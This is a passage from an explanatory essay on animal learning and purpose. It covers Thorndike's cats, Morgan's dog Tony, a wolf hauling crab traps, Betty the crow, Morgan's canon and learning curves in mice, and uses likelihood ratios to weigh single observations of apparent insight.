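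Even when an animal clearly has a goal, its persistence does not always show what the goal is. The cats paid little attention to the food outside and seemed to be struggling against confinement itself. The dogs that Thorndike tested in larger boxes paid attention to the food and worked only at the front of the box. He concluded that a dog wants to get to the food, whereas a cat wants to get out of the box. Both animals would count as persistent and docile, and both succeeded when the door opened.

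In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry defined purpose more strictly, as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. By this definition, a cat would have a purpose if it clawed the loop because clawing fitted its expectation of getting out. This is much closer to having an end in view, and learning by trial and error does not guarantee it.

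Tolman thought that learning produces expectations. As Ormrod (2008) explains his theory, an animal that has learned what an act leads to then acts in order to reach that result. The expectation of a reward influences the act that is about to come, whereas on the law of effect a reward changes the strength of the act that came before it. Unlike his definition of purpose, this claim about how animals work could be false, because an animal might be persistent and teachable without having any expectations.

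### The rabbit and the drain

A disagreement between Morgan and Hobhouse shows why someone might think expectations are needed. Andrew Wilson had reported that a dog chased a rabbit down a curved shrubbery nearly every morning, and each time the rabbit escaped into a drain at the end. One day the dog flushed out the rabbit as usual but took a short cut to the drain, waited there, and caught the rabbit. Wilson inferred that the dog had realised the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc.

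Morgan thought this far too generous. The dog had seen the rabbit go into the drain many times, so the sight of the rabbit could suggest the drain, and the dog could then run there. Hobhouse did not believe in the geometry either, but he objected that this explanation left out what the dog was after: "The dog does not want to catch a drain, but a rabbit." An idea of the drain gives the dog no reason to go there. The short cut makes sense only if the dog wants the rabbit and expects it to be at the drain shortly. Hobhouse added that the dog applied what it had learned in a new way to get something it wanted, rather than repeating what it had done before.

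Morgan replied that he had meant an expectation of the rabbit at the drain all along, so the two men again differed less than they seemed to. If the story is accurate, it is a bigger problem for the law of effect than for either man's view. Every earlier chase had ended in disappointment, and as far as we know the dog had never run straight to the drain before, so no reward could have strengthened that act. The dog may have run that way by chance, but if it did so because it expected the rabbit there, it had an end in view and possibly a simple fore-plan as well.

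But Morgan and Thorndike had warned about this kind of story. Nobody recorded what the dog did on other mornings, and it may have cut the corner several times before without catching a rabbit.

Morgan's better records of a dog learning short cuts were of Tony. When a rubber ball glanced off a wall, Tony at first followed its whole path. As the throws got faster, he learned to cut across and meet the ball after the bounce. For several days the ball bounced off the left side of a corner, and he mastered that short cut. When it then bounced off the right side, he ran left as before, searched there and then more widely, and went eleven minutes without finding it. He eventually learned to go right, but was lost again when the ball went left.

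Tony had learned by trial and error where to run, and he ran there out of habit even when the ball went somewhere else. But his eleven-minute search is good evidence that he wanted the ball, and so had an end in view.

### Success without foresight

The opposing view is that trial and error works without any end in the animal, just as natural selection works without any end in nature. Useful variations among animals arise for reasons other than their future usefulness, and the animals that have them leave more offspring. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described learning in similar terms as selection by consequences, and Donald Campbell called the general process "blind variation and selective retention". Variation is blind in this sense if it does not occur because it is going to succeed, even if some variations are more likely than others. A cat in a box is much more likely to claw than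 to lick itself, which helps it escape from most boxes sooner, but it does not claw the loop because it foresees what the loop will do.

Thorndike explicitly rejected the doctrine that needing a certain act helps to bring it about. In his view, a difficulty is only a stimulus, and the animal responds with whatever its nature and past experience have connected with it. If a response relieves the difficulty, that relief strengthens the response.

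Selection still requires something that distinguishes success from failure. Stevenson Smith tried to explain learning without this, by repetition alone. In his account, an animal has several possible responses to a situation and tries them until one ends the situation. Practice makes the responses it tried more likely next time, and those it did not try drop out. The animal performs the successful response every time, so Smith expected the others to drop out eventually and leave only that one.

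Thorndike showed that practice alone can explain this learning only if the animal doesn't repeat its mistakes. Suppose an animal has three possible responses, only one of which works. If it never repeats a failed response before it succeeds, the successful response will occur twice as often on average as either of the others, because every series of attempts ends with it and only half include any given failure. But if the animal makes each failed response six times before changing, each failure will occur three times as often as the success. Practice alone would then strengthen the failures most, and the animal would get steadily worse. Real animals do repeat their mistakes and still learn, so the success itself must have an effect beyond that of practice.

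The standard that marks an act as a success could be an idea of the end, but it does not have to be. Thorndike speculated that the standard lies in the nerve cells. Each cell would strengthen those of its connections that favour its own life processes, such as taking in food, and weaken those that hinder them. The animal would then learn to escape from boxes, although no cell represents a box or an escape. Thorndike had no direct evidence for this hypothesis, but it answers the critic who says that the law of effect takes purpose for granted, because it describes how learning could have a standard of success that the animal has no idea of.

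This standard works differently from a thermostat setting. The setting controls what the heating does now, whereas a standard of success in learning takes effect only after an act, by changing what the animal is likely to do next time. A result can therefore shape behaviour over weeks without guiding any single act, but an outcome is an end in view only if it guides the act itself.

But unlike natural selection, trial and error involves an individual that keeps trying until it succeeds. The cat in the box struggles, eats and stops. The law of effect predicts which of the cat's acts will become more common, but it doesn't explain why the cat keeps trying, which may well be because it wants to get out.

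### Ten gaps in a fence

A made-up example shows how little the learning itself requires. Its numbers are chosen for convenience, not measured from any animal.

A dog faces a fence with ten gaps, and putting its head through one of them lifts a latch and opens the gate. Each gap starts with a weight of 1. The dog picks a gap at random, with a probability equal to that gap's weight divided by the total weight. If the gate does not open, the weights stay the same and the dog picks again. Each time the dog escapes, the weight of the gap it just used increases by 9.

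After *n* escapes, the right gap has a weight of 1 + 9*n* and the other nine still have 1 each. The chance that the dog tries the right gap first is therefore (1 + 9*n*)/(10 + 9*n*).

| Escapes so far | Weight of the right gap | Total weight | Chance of trying it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 28 | 37 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 55 | 64 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 109 | 118 | 0.92 |

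On average the dog tries ten gaps on its first outing, about two on its second, and hardly more than one after a dozen escapes. The rule stores only ten numbers, none of which represents the latch, the road or a sequence of acts that leads from one to the other. Yet someone who first saw the dog after a dozen escapes would probably think it understood the latch.

The example works without a prior plan, which proves that an animal doesn't need one to go from fumbling to fluent success. It is no evidence that real dogs follow this rule. Tony's similar pace, about a dozen outings, doesn't support the rule either, because the speed in the example depends on the gain chosen. With a gain of 1 per escape, the chance after twelve escapes would be 0.59, and with a gain of 90, it would reach 0.91 after a single escape.

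A dog that understood the latch after its first few escapes, but had a few lapses of attention, could produce much the same record, so the example also doesn't show that animals never plan.

The rule also leaves open whether the dog has an end, because it doesn't explain why the dog puts its head through gaps. The dog may want to reach the road, it may be restless, or it may do this whenever it reaches the fence. If it does want to reach the road, the rule describes how it learns the means to an end it already has. But the rule alone doesn't account for a change in what the dog wants. If the dog lost all interest in the road but still looked through gaps out of boredom, the weights would stay the same and it would still go to the latch first 92 per cent of the time.

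A learner can also have a definite end in view and remember little more than a movement. *No learning where to go without first knowing where you're coming from* (2013) describes experiments in which students used a joystick to find an invisible target on a blank screen. The target took up 0.28 per cent of the search area, and a beep told them when they had found it. Thirty students began every search from the centre, and over ten searches for the same target their paths became much shorter. Another fifteen began each search from a different place and learned little or nothing, even though the target stayed where it was.

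All the students knew what they were trying to find, so they had an end in view. If they had learned where the target was, they should have been able to approach it from anywhere. The results suggest they had mostly learned a path for the hand to follow. The second task may also have been harder in other ways, since the students had nothing to look at during a search and had to relate a new starting point to an unseen target.

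Some animals seem to learn more than a fixed movement. Agar describes a dog belonging to the psychologist William McDougall, which learned to open a food box by turning a button, pushing down a board and then pressing a lever. It did the first two steps in either order, using either its paw or its nose. Tony, by contrast, always used the back of his head. The simplest explanation is that McDougall's dog had learned what had to happen to the button and the board. But it may have been rewarded at different times for using its paw and its nose, and a rule like the one at the fence could then have strengthened both movements.

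### Trials in imagination

So far, every trial has been something the animal actually does. Now suppose the dog stands still in front of the fence and imagines putting its head through one gap after another. It imagines the gate staying shut each time until it comes to the gap by the latch, where it imagines the gate swinging open. Then it walks to that gap and puts its head through.

This is still trial and error, since the dog comes up with possibilities, perhaps at random, and keeps the one that succeeds. But it is also planning, because the dog has settled on the means before it moves. Trial and error excludes a prior plan only when all the trials take place in the world rather than in the dog's head.

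To try out actions in its imagination, the dog needs two abilities that the ten weights do not supply. It must be able to predict what would happen if it put its head through a given gap, so it must already know something about gates and latches or be able to see how they work. It must also be able to judge whether the predicted result would give it what it wants. The predicted result then guides the act, so in this case the dog has an end in view as well as a plan. Thorndike saw no sign of this in his cats, which never seemed to look the situation over before they started clawing. Wolfgang Köhler later gave chimpanzees problems that they had a better chance to look over before acting.

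Planning of this kind does not guarantee success at the first attempt. Suppose the dog has never opened the gate, and its predictions are right nine times out of ten for every gap. It imagines gaps at random, making a new prediction each time, until it predicts that one will open the gate. Each time, the chance that it imagines the right gap and predicts that it will work is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that it imagines a wrong gap and mistakenly predicts that it will work is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. The dog's first real attempt therefore succeeds half the time, slightly less often than an attempt by the dog that has no plan but has escaped once before.

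## What can be concluded from one observation?

When a dog imagines trying different gaps, an onlooker sees nothing until it acts, and the act may look just like a practised trick. Much of the early evidence about clever animals consisted of single acts that somebody happened to see and write down. George Romanes filled *Animal Intelligence* (1882) with such reports, on animals from amoebas and molluscs to elephants and great apes. He took them from the scientific literature, his own notes and his correspondents. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, he meant them as a stock of facts from which researchers could work out how minds had evolved.

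### Facts and inferences

Morgan complained in 1886 that the reports mixed facts with inferences. In one of his examples, an orang-utan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key. The witness wrote that the animal had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Anyone present could see the knots come undone, but the recognition was an inference, and Morgan pointed out that another witness might not have made it.

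The witness's phrase contains two inferences. The first is that the orang-utan wanted the key, and so had an end in view. The second is that it knew the knots were keeping it from the key, and so understood the means. It might instead have picked at the knots because it liked doing so, and only then found that the rope was long enough. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would want to know whether it reached for the key after each knot, whether it had untied knots before, and whether it also untied knots in ropes that were already long enough.

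Romanes was more careful than his reputation suggests. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, discusses one of the stories that critics held against Romanes. A Mrs Hutton saw ants bury other ants, and reported that they had also killed some for trying to run off without doing their share of the digging. Thomas argues that Romanes wanted her only as a witness to the burying. Romanes followed her story with a clergyman's account of ants burying their dead, which mentioned no killings, and suggested that burial was an instinct that evolved because it was sanitary. But he usually printed reports in full without disowning their interpretations, so many readers assumed that he accepted them. Thomas concedes that Romanes sometimes did accept too much, as with the cats that opened latches.

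A second witness is a good check on whether ants bury their dead, but a much poorer check on why, since two people can see the same act and misread it in the same way.

In 1886 Morgan also had a more general doubt about explaining what animals do. An observer looks into his own mind for what would make him act as the animal does, then supposes that something similar is going on in the animal. He can check such a guess about another person by asking them, but he can't ask an animal. Morgan compared the attempt to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature, and recommended that scientists study animals' habits and leave their motives alone. Romanes objected that this argument would also rule out a science of the human mind, since he saw no reason to assume that talking to people is a reliable check on what they think. By 1890 Morgan had largely given up the general doubt, and he later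 turned from anecdotes to experiments on how behaviour develops.

### Weighing one success

Suppose we have an accurate, purely factual report that a dog walked up to a gate, lifted the latch and left. How much should this change an observer's mind about whether the dog had a prior plan?

One way to answer is with a likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under another. The observer starts with some odds on the two explanations and multiplies them by the ratio:

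odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the dog either worked out how to lift the latch before it first did so, or learned to lift it by trial and error. Suppose also that the observer starts with odds of 1 to 20 in favour of the first explanation, a probability of about 0.05. The numbers here are invented.

If the dog has been using the gate for months, it will probably do so smoothly however it first learned. Suppose the chance of a smooth success is 0.9 under both explanations, which allows for the odd distraction. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds do not change. Watching more closely would not help if the only thing to see is a smooth success.

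Now suppose the observer knows that the dog has never encountered a latch. A dog with a good plan still succeeds smoothly with a probability of 0.9, but a dog without one does so only by luck, say with a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds of a plan rise to 9 to 20, a probability of 9/29, or 0.31. The same act is now considerable evidence of a plan, although a plan is still less likely than not.

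Often the observer doesn't know whether the dog has practised. If he thinks both equally likely, he would expect a dog that learns by trial and error to succeed smoothly with probability 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratio is only 1.8.

| What the observer sees | Probability if it planned | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
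| Smooth success by a practised dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Smooth success by a dog that may or may not have practised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Smooth success on a first encounter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.31 |
| Smooth success on a first encounter with a lock that luck opens once in a hundred times | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.82 |
| No smooth success on a first encounter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

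The fourth row shows why complicated problems make better tests. If luck would almost never produce the solution, a single success on a first encounter can make it more likely than not that the agent had a plan, even for an observer who initially doubted it.

The last row probably overstates the case against the dog having a plan. It assumes that a planner nearly always succeeds on its first attempt, but planners can be wrong about latches. The imaginary dog at the fence, whose predictions were right nine times out of ten, still failed on half of its first attempts. If the planner's chance of succeeding on its first attempt is 0.5 instead of 0.9, a smooth first success has a ratio of 5 and a failure has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so one failure is only weak evidence against a plan.

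The ratio also depends on how much of the occasion the observer considers. Tony lifted the latch, then turned away and looked elsewhere. If a dog with a plan would turn away one time in twenty, and a dog that had lifted the latch by accident would do so half the time, the turning away alone favours accident over plan by ten to one. One occasion can therefore be strong evidence against a plan, if the observer is there early enough and keeps watching after the success.

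### Which successes get reported

The calculation assumes that the observer picked the dog before knowing what it would do, but Romanes's correspondents wrote to him because they had seen an animal do something remarkable.

Suppose a dog that doesn't understand latches has a one in a thousand chance of doing something at a gate that looks like insight. If 10,000 such dogs each try once, about ten will do it by luck. If only those dogs' owners write to a collector of animal stories, the collector will receive about ten accurate reports of apparent insight, even though none of the dogs planned anything.

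The same performance would be strong evidence if the dog had been chosen in advance. If a dog that plans would produce it with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't with probability 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.001 = 900. But the collector learns only that at least one of 10,000 owners saw such a performance. The chance of that is over 99.99 per cent even if no dog ever plans, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. Thorndike's example of a cat clawing at a doorknob is weak evidence for the same reason, since books report such cats and leave out the ones that sit and yowl.

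Honest and observant witnesses do not solve this problem, because all ten stories are true. It would help to know how many animals had the chance to do the same thing and did not. Two hundred stories from 10,000 dogs would be far too many to explain by a one-in-a-thousand fluke. Romanes's readers could not make this calculation, because nobody knew how many dogs there were or how often a dog succeeds by luck.

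### A wolf and a crab trap

A recent observation of a wolf avoids most of these faults. A camera recorded the animal's behaviour, and two ecologists published the sequence step by step, keeping their interpretation mostly separate.

The Haíɫzaqv Nation, on the coast of British Columbia, traps European green crabs to control their invasion. Each trap is a rigid frame covered in netting, with a plastic cup of bait fixed inside. The Nation's Guardians, who monitor the territory, had used the traps since 2021. From 2023 something kept damaging them near the town of Bella Bella, with damage ranging from small tears in the netting to wrecked traps. Bears and wolves seemed likely, but some of the damaged traps stayed underwater even at low tide, so people wondered about seals, sea lions or otters. On 28 May 2024 a pilot set of cameras went up, pointing at traps in places where damage had occurred.

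Artelle and Paquet (2025), in *Potential Tool Use by Wolves (Canis lupus)*, describe a three-minute visit that one of the cameras recorded the next day. The tide was fairly high and the trap was under water. A female wolf came out of the sea with the trap's buoy in her mouth, carried it up the beach and dropped it. She went back down, picked up the line and pulled it up the beach until part of the trap emerged. She dropped the line, went down again and used it to haul the trap further up. Then she picked up the trap and carried it to shallower water, where she chewed at the bait cup through the netting until it came away from its lid. In the next clip, the netting at the bottom was torn open and she had the cup in her mouth. She put it down, ate the bait and left.

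To Artelle and Paquet, this sequence appears to show a sophisticated understanding of how the buoy was connected to the bait. The wolf could not see the trap from the shore when she began, yet she seemed to know that the buoy was on a rope, that the rope led to a trap, and that the trap held food. She worked quickly and without distraction, and they describe her with Köhler's phrase for his chimpanzees, "unwaveringly purposeful". They accept that trial and error can produce complicated behaviour, and that even insects can learn tool-like ways of getting at food they cannot see. But they suggest that when an animal carries out several steps repeatedly and efficiently, the simplest explanation might include some grasp of cause and effect, as people would assume if a human did it.

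The first row of the table poses a problem for their argument. They also say that the wolf's speed and the other damaged traps nearby suggest that she had done this before. If she had, we would expect her to be fast however she had learned. Stronger evidence that she was practised therefore makes her smoothness weaker evidence about whether she ever had a fore-plan.

Artelle and Paquet themselves describe how she could have learned without one. Many of the traps lie exposed at low tide, where a wolf can walk up to them. A wolf might first have raided those, then traps slightly under water, and finally fully submerged ones, with each step only a little harder than the last. Artelle and Paquet also consider whether a wolf might have copied the Guardians, but the Guardians lift the traps straight up into boats rather than dragging them ashore.

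On 14 February 2025, a camera recorded a different wolf pulling the line of a partly submerged trap. When the camera was next triggered, eight minutes later, that trap and another were on the beach with their bait cups gone. This fits the learning process that Artelle and Paquet suggest, in which partly submerged traps are the middle stage. The support is weak because they do not know whether this wolf can also retrieve fully submerged traps, and nobody has followed a single wolf from one stage to the next. The recording also does not show whether one wolf learned from the other. By the time they published, the permanent cameras in the area had not recorded another fully submerged trap coming out of the water.

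Selective reporting is less of a worry here than with Romanes's dogs. The camera was already pointing at the traps because they kept getting damaged, and it recorded a wolf within about a day. A one-in-a-thousand fluke would be very unlikely to happen that soon.

The film is also fairly good evidence that the wolf had an end in view. She went back to the line twice, changed what she was doing as the trap came closer, and stopped when she had eaten. A wolf playing with a buoy would have had little reason to do all this. She could have been running through a series of habits, each set off by the result of the last, but even then she probably wanted food when she started. The three minutes of film give little evidence about whether she worked out beforehand that hauling the line would bring it.

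The cameras were set up to find out which animal was attacking the traps, and one film was very useful for this. It showed that a wolf can pull a trap ashore from under water, so damage to a submerged trap no longer points to a seal or an otter. This conclusion does not depend on what the wolf understood or how she had learned to do it.

### Betty's hook

The missing information about the wolf is about one animal's past, but for Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, an important part of the missing information was about her species.

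Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported on a crow named Betty in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002). Their experiment tested whether crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one. Food was in a small bucket at the bottom of an upright tube, and a crow could use the hook to lift the bucket by its handle. On one trial, Betty's companion took the hooked wire away. Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did the same in most of the later trials in which she had only straight wire.

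This looked like a case from the fourth row of the table. Crows don't find wire in the forest, and it seemed very unlikely that a bird would bend it into a useful shape by luck. But in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that bending tools is part of the species' natural behaviour. Betty may have bent the wire the way other New Caledonian crows bend plant stems.

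Suppose that a crow with no idea what a hook is for would bend a piece of wire like this once in a hundred times, and that a crow with a plan would do so with probability 0.9. Betty's first hook then has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of a plan. If a crow without a plan would instead bend any pliable tool about one time in three, the ratio falls to 2.7, even though Betty's behaviour is the same. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of what a crow without a plan would do, and that estimate has to come from watching other crows.

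Betty may still have had a plan, despite the later finding. A crow could inherit a tendency to bend things and still bend a particular wire because she expects a hook to catch the handle. But her first hook was such good evidence of a plan because it seemed unlikely that she would make it without one. The later finding makes that more likely, so the hook is now weaker evidence.

*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, describes a similar puzzle from Morgan's *Animal Behaviour*. Morgan marvelled at a digger wasp that picked up a pebble in her jaws and used it as a hammer to pack down the earth over her burrow. To judge how clever this was, one would need to know whether she had invented the technique or whether it is common among wasps of her kind.

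### Morgan's canon

When the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is for a practised trick, an observer has to rely on what he believed before he saw it. Many psychologists have then applied Morgan's canon and preferred the explanation that needs only the lower mental process. For the wolf, that explanation would be trial and error.

Thomas argues that people often misread the canon as meaning that the simplest explanation is best, and that this misreading began early and spread partly through E. G. Boring's standard history of experimental psychology. In 1894 Morgan had granted that it may well be simpler to suppose that an animal reasoned than to trace its behaviour to a complicated history of experience. But he wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". His example was that it would also be simpler to suppose that an earthquake had made the canyon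 of the Colorado than that a stream had worn it away over long ages.

Thomas takes "lower" to mean earlier in evolution. Higher faculties developed out of lower ones, so an observer needs good reason to assume that a species has developed the higher one. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes a qualification Morgan added in 1903, that the canon does not rule out a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has it. If separate tests had shown that wolves work out how to retrieve things they cannot see, an observer could say that this wolf had done so without violating the canon.

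Put this way, the canon is advice about the odds to start from, and critics have asked what justifies it. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that different kinds of simplicity can favour different conclusions. The entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and humans learn about causes. Supposing that chimpanzees do too may require fewer evolutionary changes than supposing that they do not, but it credits them with more mental processes. A rule to choose the simpler hypothesis does not settle whether to count evolutionary changes or mental processes. Simon Fitzpatrick went further in his 2008 paper *Doing away with Morgan's canon*, and the entry lists him among the philosophers who think the canon impedes research.

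Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, names Cecilia Heyes with Fitzpatrick among those who deny that the canon is a legitimate basis for choosing between explanations. Yet the paper of hers that he cites is a qualified defence of associative learning, the kind of explanation that people usually invoke the canon to support. These positions are compatible, because a researcher can take associative learning seriously on good evidence that the species in question learns that way, without favouring it for being "lower". The encyclopedia entry recommends a limited use of the canon along these lines and cites Heyes's paper in support.

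This seems to be the right way to apply the canon to the wolf. Associative learning is found in nearly all vertebrates, so trial and error is a real possibility for her, and anyone who claims that she had a plan needs evidence that makes trial and error less likely. The canon is not evidence that she lacked a plan, so it is well supported that she need not have planned what she did, but not that she didn't plan it.

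Sober has since come to view Morgan's reasoning more favourably. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree with the general view among philosophers that Morgan's own argument for the canon is fatally flawed. They trace the argument to his assumptions that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

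The first assumption would not be enough alone. It implies that at least as many animals have the lower faculty as have both, but not that an animal with the lower faculty probably lacks the higher one. The second assumption helps to support the latter claim. If trial and error already gets a wolf the bait, then getting the bait is no reason to think that wolves evolved a capacity to plan. They might still have evolved one because it helped them with something else, such as hunting, and then used it on crab traps. Clatterbuck and Sober call the argument good, but say their main aim is to show where it fits in Morgan's thought, not to defend it or the canon.

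Scientists seem less troubled by the canon than philosophers are. Over 70 per cent of the researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important for interpreting experiments on animal cognition. But many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly. Most of its defenders were defending a related principle, such as parsimony, so researchers who agree that the canon matters can mean different things by it.

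In a survey published in 2025, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues asked over 200 comparative psychologists about Morgan's canon. According to the encyclopedia entry, these scientists did not seem to see it as separating associative from cognitive explanations, although the published debates often treat it that way. *Morgan's ghosts* concludes that researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly and less dogmatically than before. Surveys like these can show how scientists use the canon, but not whether it leads them to true explanations.

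### When one occasion is enough

Morgan warned in 1930 that a single observation is not enough. That is true of Tony once he was practised, and of the wolf if the question is how she learned to retrieve the trap. But the warning is too strong as a general rule, because one observation is enough to show that an animal can do something. It can also be good evidence against a plan, as it was when Tony turned away from the gate.

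A single success can also be good evidence for understanding if the animal has had no chance to learn the answer. Psychologists rely on this to test whether an animal has grasped a general idea, such as being the odd one out among several objects. Thomas explains that the animal has to do better than chance on the first trial of each new problem. From the second trial onwards, a good score might only mean that the animal remembers the first.

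One correct choice is weak evidence that an animal understands oddness. An animal that picks at random from three objects will be right a third of the time, so a correct choice favours understanding over guessing by a likelihood ratio of at most 3. Retrieving a submerged trap on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence, because it is far less likely to happen by luck.

It is hard to be sure that a problem is new, however. The animal may have met it before, unobserved. It may have already solved a problem so similar that only a small step was left. Artelle and Paquet think this could have happened with the submerged traps. Or, as with Betty, its species may already do something similar in the wild. An observer who can rule out all three has good reason to give a single success a lot of weight.

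Observers in the field can seldom exclude them. Near Bella Bella, the most informative film would show a wolf's first encounter with a buoy whose trap was out of sight. Someone would have needed to place a camera before the damage began, but people put cameras there because of the damage.

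## What do repeated observations add, and when do they mislead?

A camera left near Bella Bella for a year, starting before the damage began, might have filmed a wolf's first encounter with a buoy and then fifty more visits. The early films would show how the behaviour developed, but the fiftieth would probably add very little to the forty-ninth because both would show the finished behaviour. If the Guardians had changed something halfway through the year, such as tying some buoys to traps without bait, the later films could have provided evidence that no number of identical visits would provide.

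Seeing the finished behaviour again mainly helps to rule out a fluke. If a dog could open a latch only by luck, with a one in ten chance on every try, the chance of three successes in a row would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. An observer who sees three in a row can therefore be fairly sure that the dog is not just lucky. Further successes hardly help to show whether the dog worked out the latch beforehand or learned it by trial and error, since a practised dog succeeds either way.

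### Watching a habit form

Morgan's remedy was to observe animals' habits from the start. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, he was already recommending in 1886 that scientists study how habits originate, at what age they appear and whether learning plays a part. Between about 1891 and 1894 he experimented on chicks and ducklings. Historians disagree about why he turned to experiments. Robert Boakes attributes much of the change to the birds' behaviour, which contradicted some of what Morgan had already published. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich emphasise letters he received from T. Mann Jones, a largely forgotten figure who they think substantially influenced Morgan's interest in development.

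Chicks suit this method because someone who raises one from hatching can know nearly everything that has happened to it. Tony, by contrast, already knew the garden gate when Morgan began to watch him. One of Morgan's chicks, Blackie, escaped from an experimental poultry yard by pulling down the corner of a newspaper. Morgan knew that Blackie was profiting by a chance experience, though a visitor might have thought the chick had a plan of escape. He considered this the same kind of achievement as Tony's trick with the latch.

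As with Tony, an observer who sees that the first success was an accident can rule out a prior plan, but still doesn't know what the act depends on later. Watching from the start also lets the observer tell some learned acts from unlearned ones, since an animal that performs an act fully formed at its first opportunity cannot have learned it by practising.

### Gradual and sudden learning

Thorndike drew a bolder conclusion from the early stages, taking the gradual fall in his cats' escape times as evidence against reasoning. He later tested monkeys, which learned much faster, but in a passage that Morgan quotes he concluded that they still did not learn "quickly enough" for anyone to suppose that they had the kind of ideas that reasoning requires. He does not specify in that passage how quickly they would have had to learn.

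This argument depends on the assumption that gradual improvement in the record reflects gradual learning in the animal, but averaging across animals can make sudden learning look gradual. Imagine ten cats, each of which takes 100 seconds to escape until it suddenly masters the box, and 10 seconds on every trial after that. The first cat improves after one trial, the second after two, and so on. The group's average time falls by 9 seconds a trial, from 100 seconds on the first trial to 10 on the eleventh, although no cat ever takes between 10 and 100 seconds.

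*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that the psychologist William Estes warned early on that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average. In *The learning curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) analysed the records of individual animals and found that many went abruptly from an untrained to a trained level of performance, often within ten trials.

Thorndike timed his cats one by one, so this criticism does not apply to him directly. But Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) point out in *Slow or sudden* that averaging one animal's trials can also hide changes in its performance. Cat 12's average time fell smoothly from one group of six trials to the next, but within the first group the cat improved greatly and then relapsed.

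Some of the best evidence for sudden changes comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice wandered between a cage and a maze of branching tunnels for seven hours in the dark, without being trained or handled. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a port that gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice were short of water, and all of them found the port within 2,000 seconds. At first their trips from the entrance to the water could pass through hundreds of junctions. After about ten drinks they were making the trip efficiently, which takes six correct choices in a row. A mouse that chose at random among the three ways at each junction would get all six right about once in 729 trips.

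One mouse found the water port after 75 seconds in the maze. At 1,380 seconds it suddenly began to collect water five times as often. At 2,070 seconds it also began to make five times as many long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze. Until then, it had made such trips no more often than equally long ones to comparable dead ends without water. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed a sudden change in their long trips, and the others improved more gradually.

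Rosenberg and colleagues describe these changes as suggesting moments of insight. They may be, but an animal can also improve abruptly without insight. In the example of the ten gaps in a fence, the same simple rule produces gradual learning when the gain from each escape is small, and sudden improvement after one escape when the gain is large.

A slow process can also have a sudden effect if the animal does nothing until the process passes a threshold. Suppose that the strength of its learning after *n* trials is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and that it acts only when this exceeds 0.65. After nine trials the strength is 0.61 and the animal still does nothing. After ten it is just over 0.65 and the animal acts, which would look to an observer like a discovery. Justin Harris found that a model with this kind of threshold fitted the records of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser as well as the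 curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. His rats were often slow to start responding, but their responses then increased relatively gradually, so abrupt learning is not universal either.

The animal may also have learned something well before it acts on it. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe experiments in which mice had to lick after one tone to get water and hold back after another. The experimenters occasionally ran trials with no water available, and early in training the mice distinguished the tones better on these than on ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest that eagerness for the water, or a tendency to explore, was hiding what the mice had already learned. A mouse that suddenly improves on ordinary trials could then be starting to use knowledge it already had.

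Some of that knowledge may even come before the first reward. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) used computer models to estimate when mice were learning in a labyrinth that could be rearranged. The models suggest that much of the learning happened while the mice were exploring, before they had found any reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, two brain regions that researchers often credit with rapid learning, could still learn the route. They improved later than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. The paper is a preprint and its estimate depends on the models, but the results are a good reason not to treat late improvement as a sign of slow learning.

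So the shape of a learning curve is weak evidence for or against insight. It is more useful to know what the animal can do after it has improved. The mice in Rosenberg's maze came to reach the water from many different places, unlike the students with the joystick, who had mostly learned a movement from one starting point. But this does not show that a mouse represented the whole route. In a branching maze there is only one direct way between any two places, so a mouse that has learned which way to turn at each junction can reach the water from anywhere. At about 2,000 choices an hour, it had many chances to learn the turns separately.

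### Tony and the corner

Morgan's games with Tony and the rubber ball show how much an observer can learn by changing the situation. While every throw glanced off the left side of the corner, two explanations fitted Tony's short cut equally well. He might have seen from the throw where the ball would go, or he might have learned to run left at that corner. No number of further throws to the left would have shown which explanation was right.

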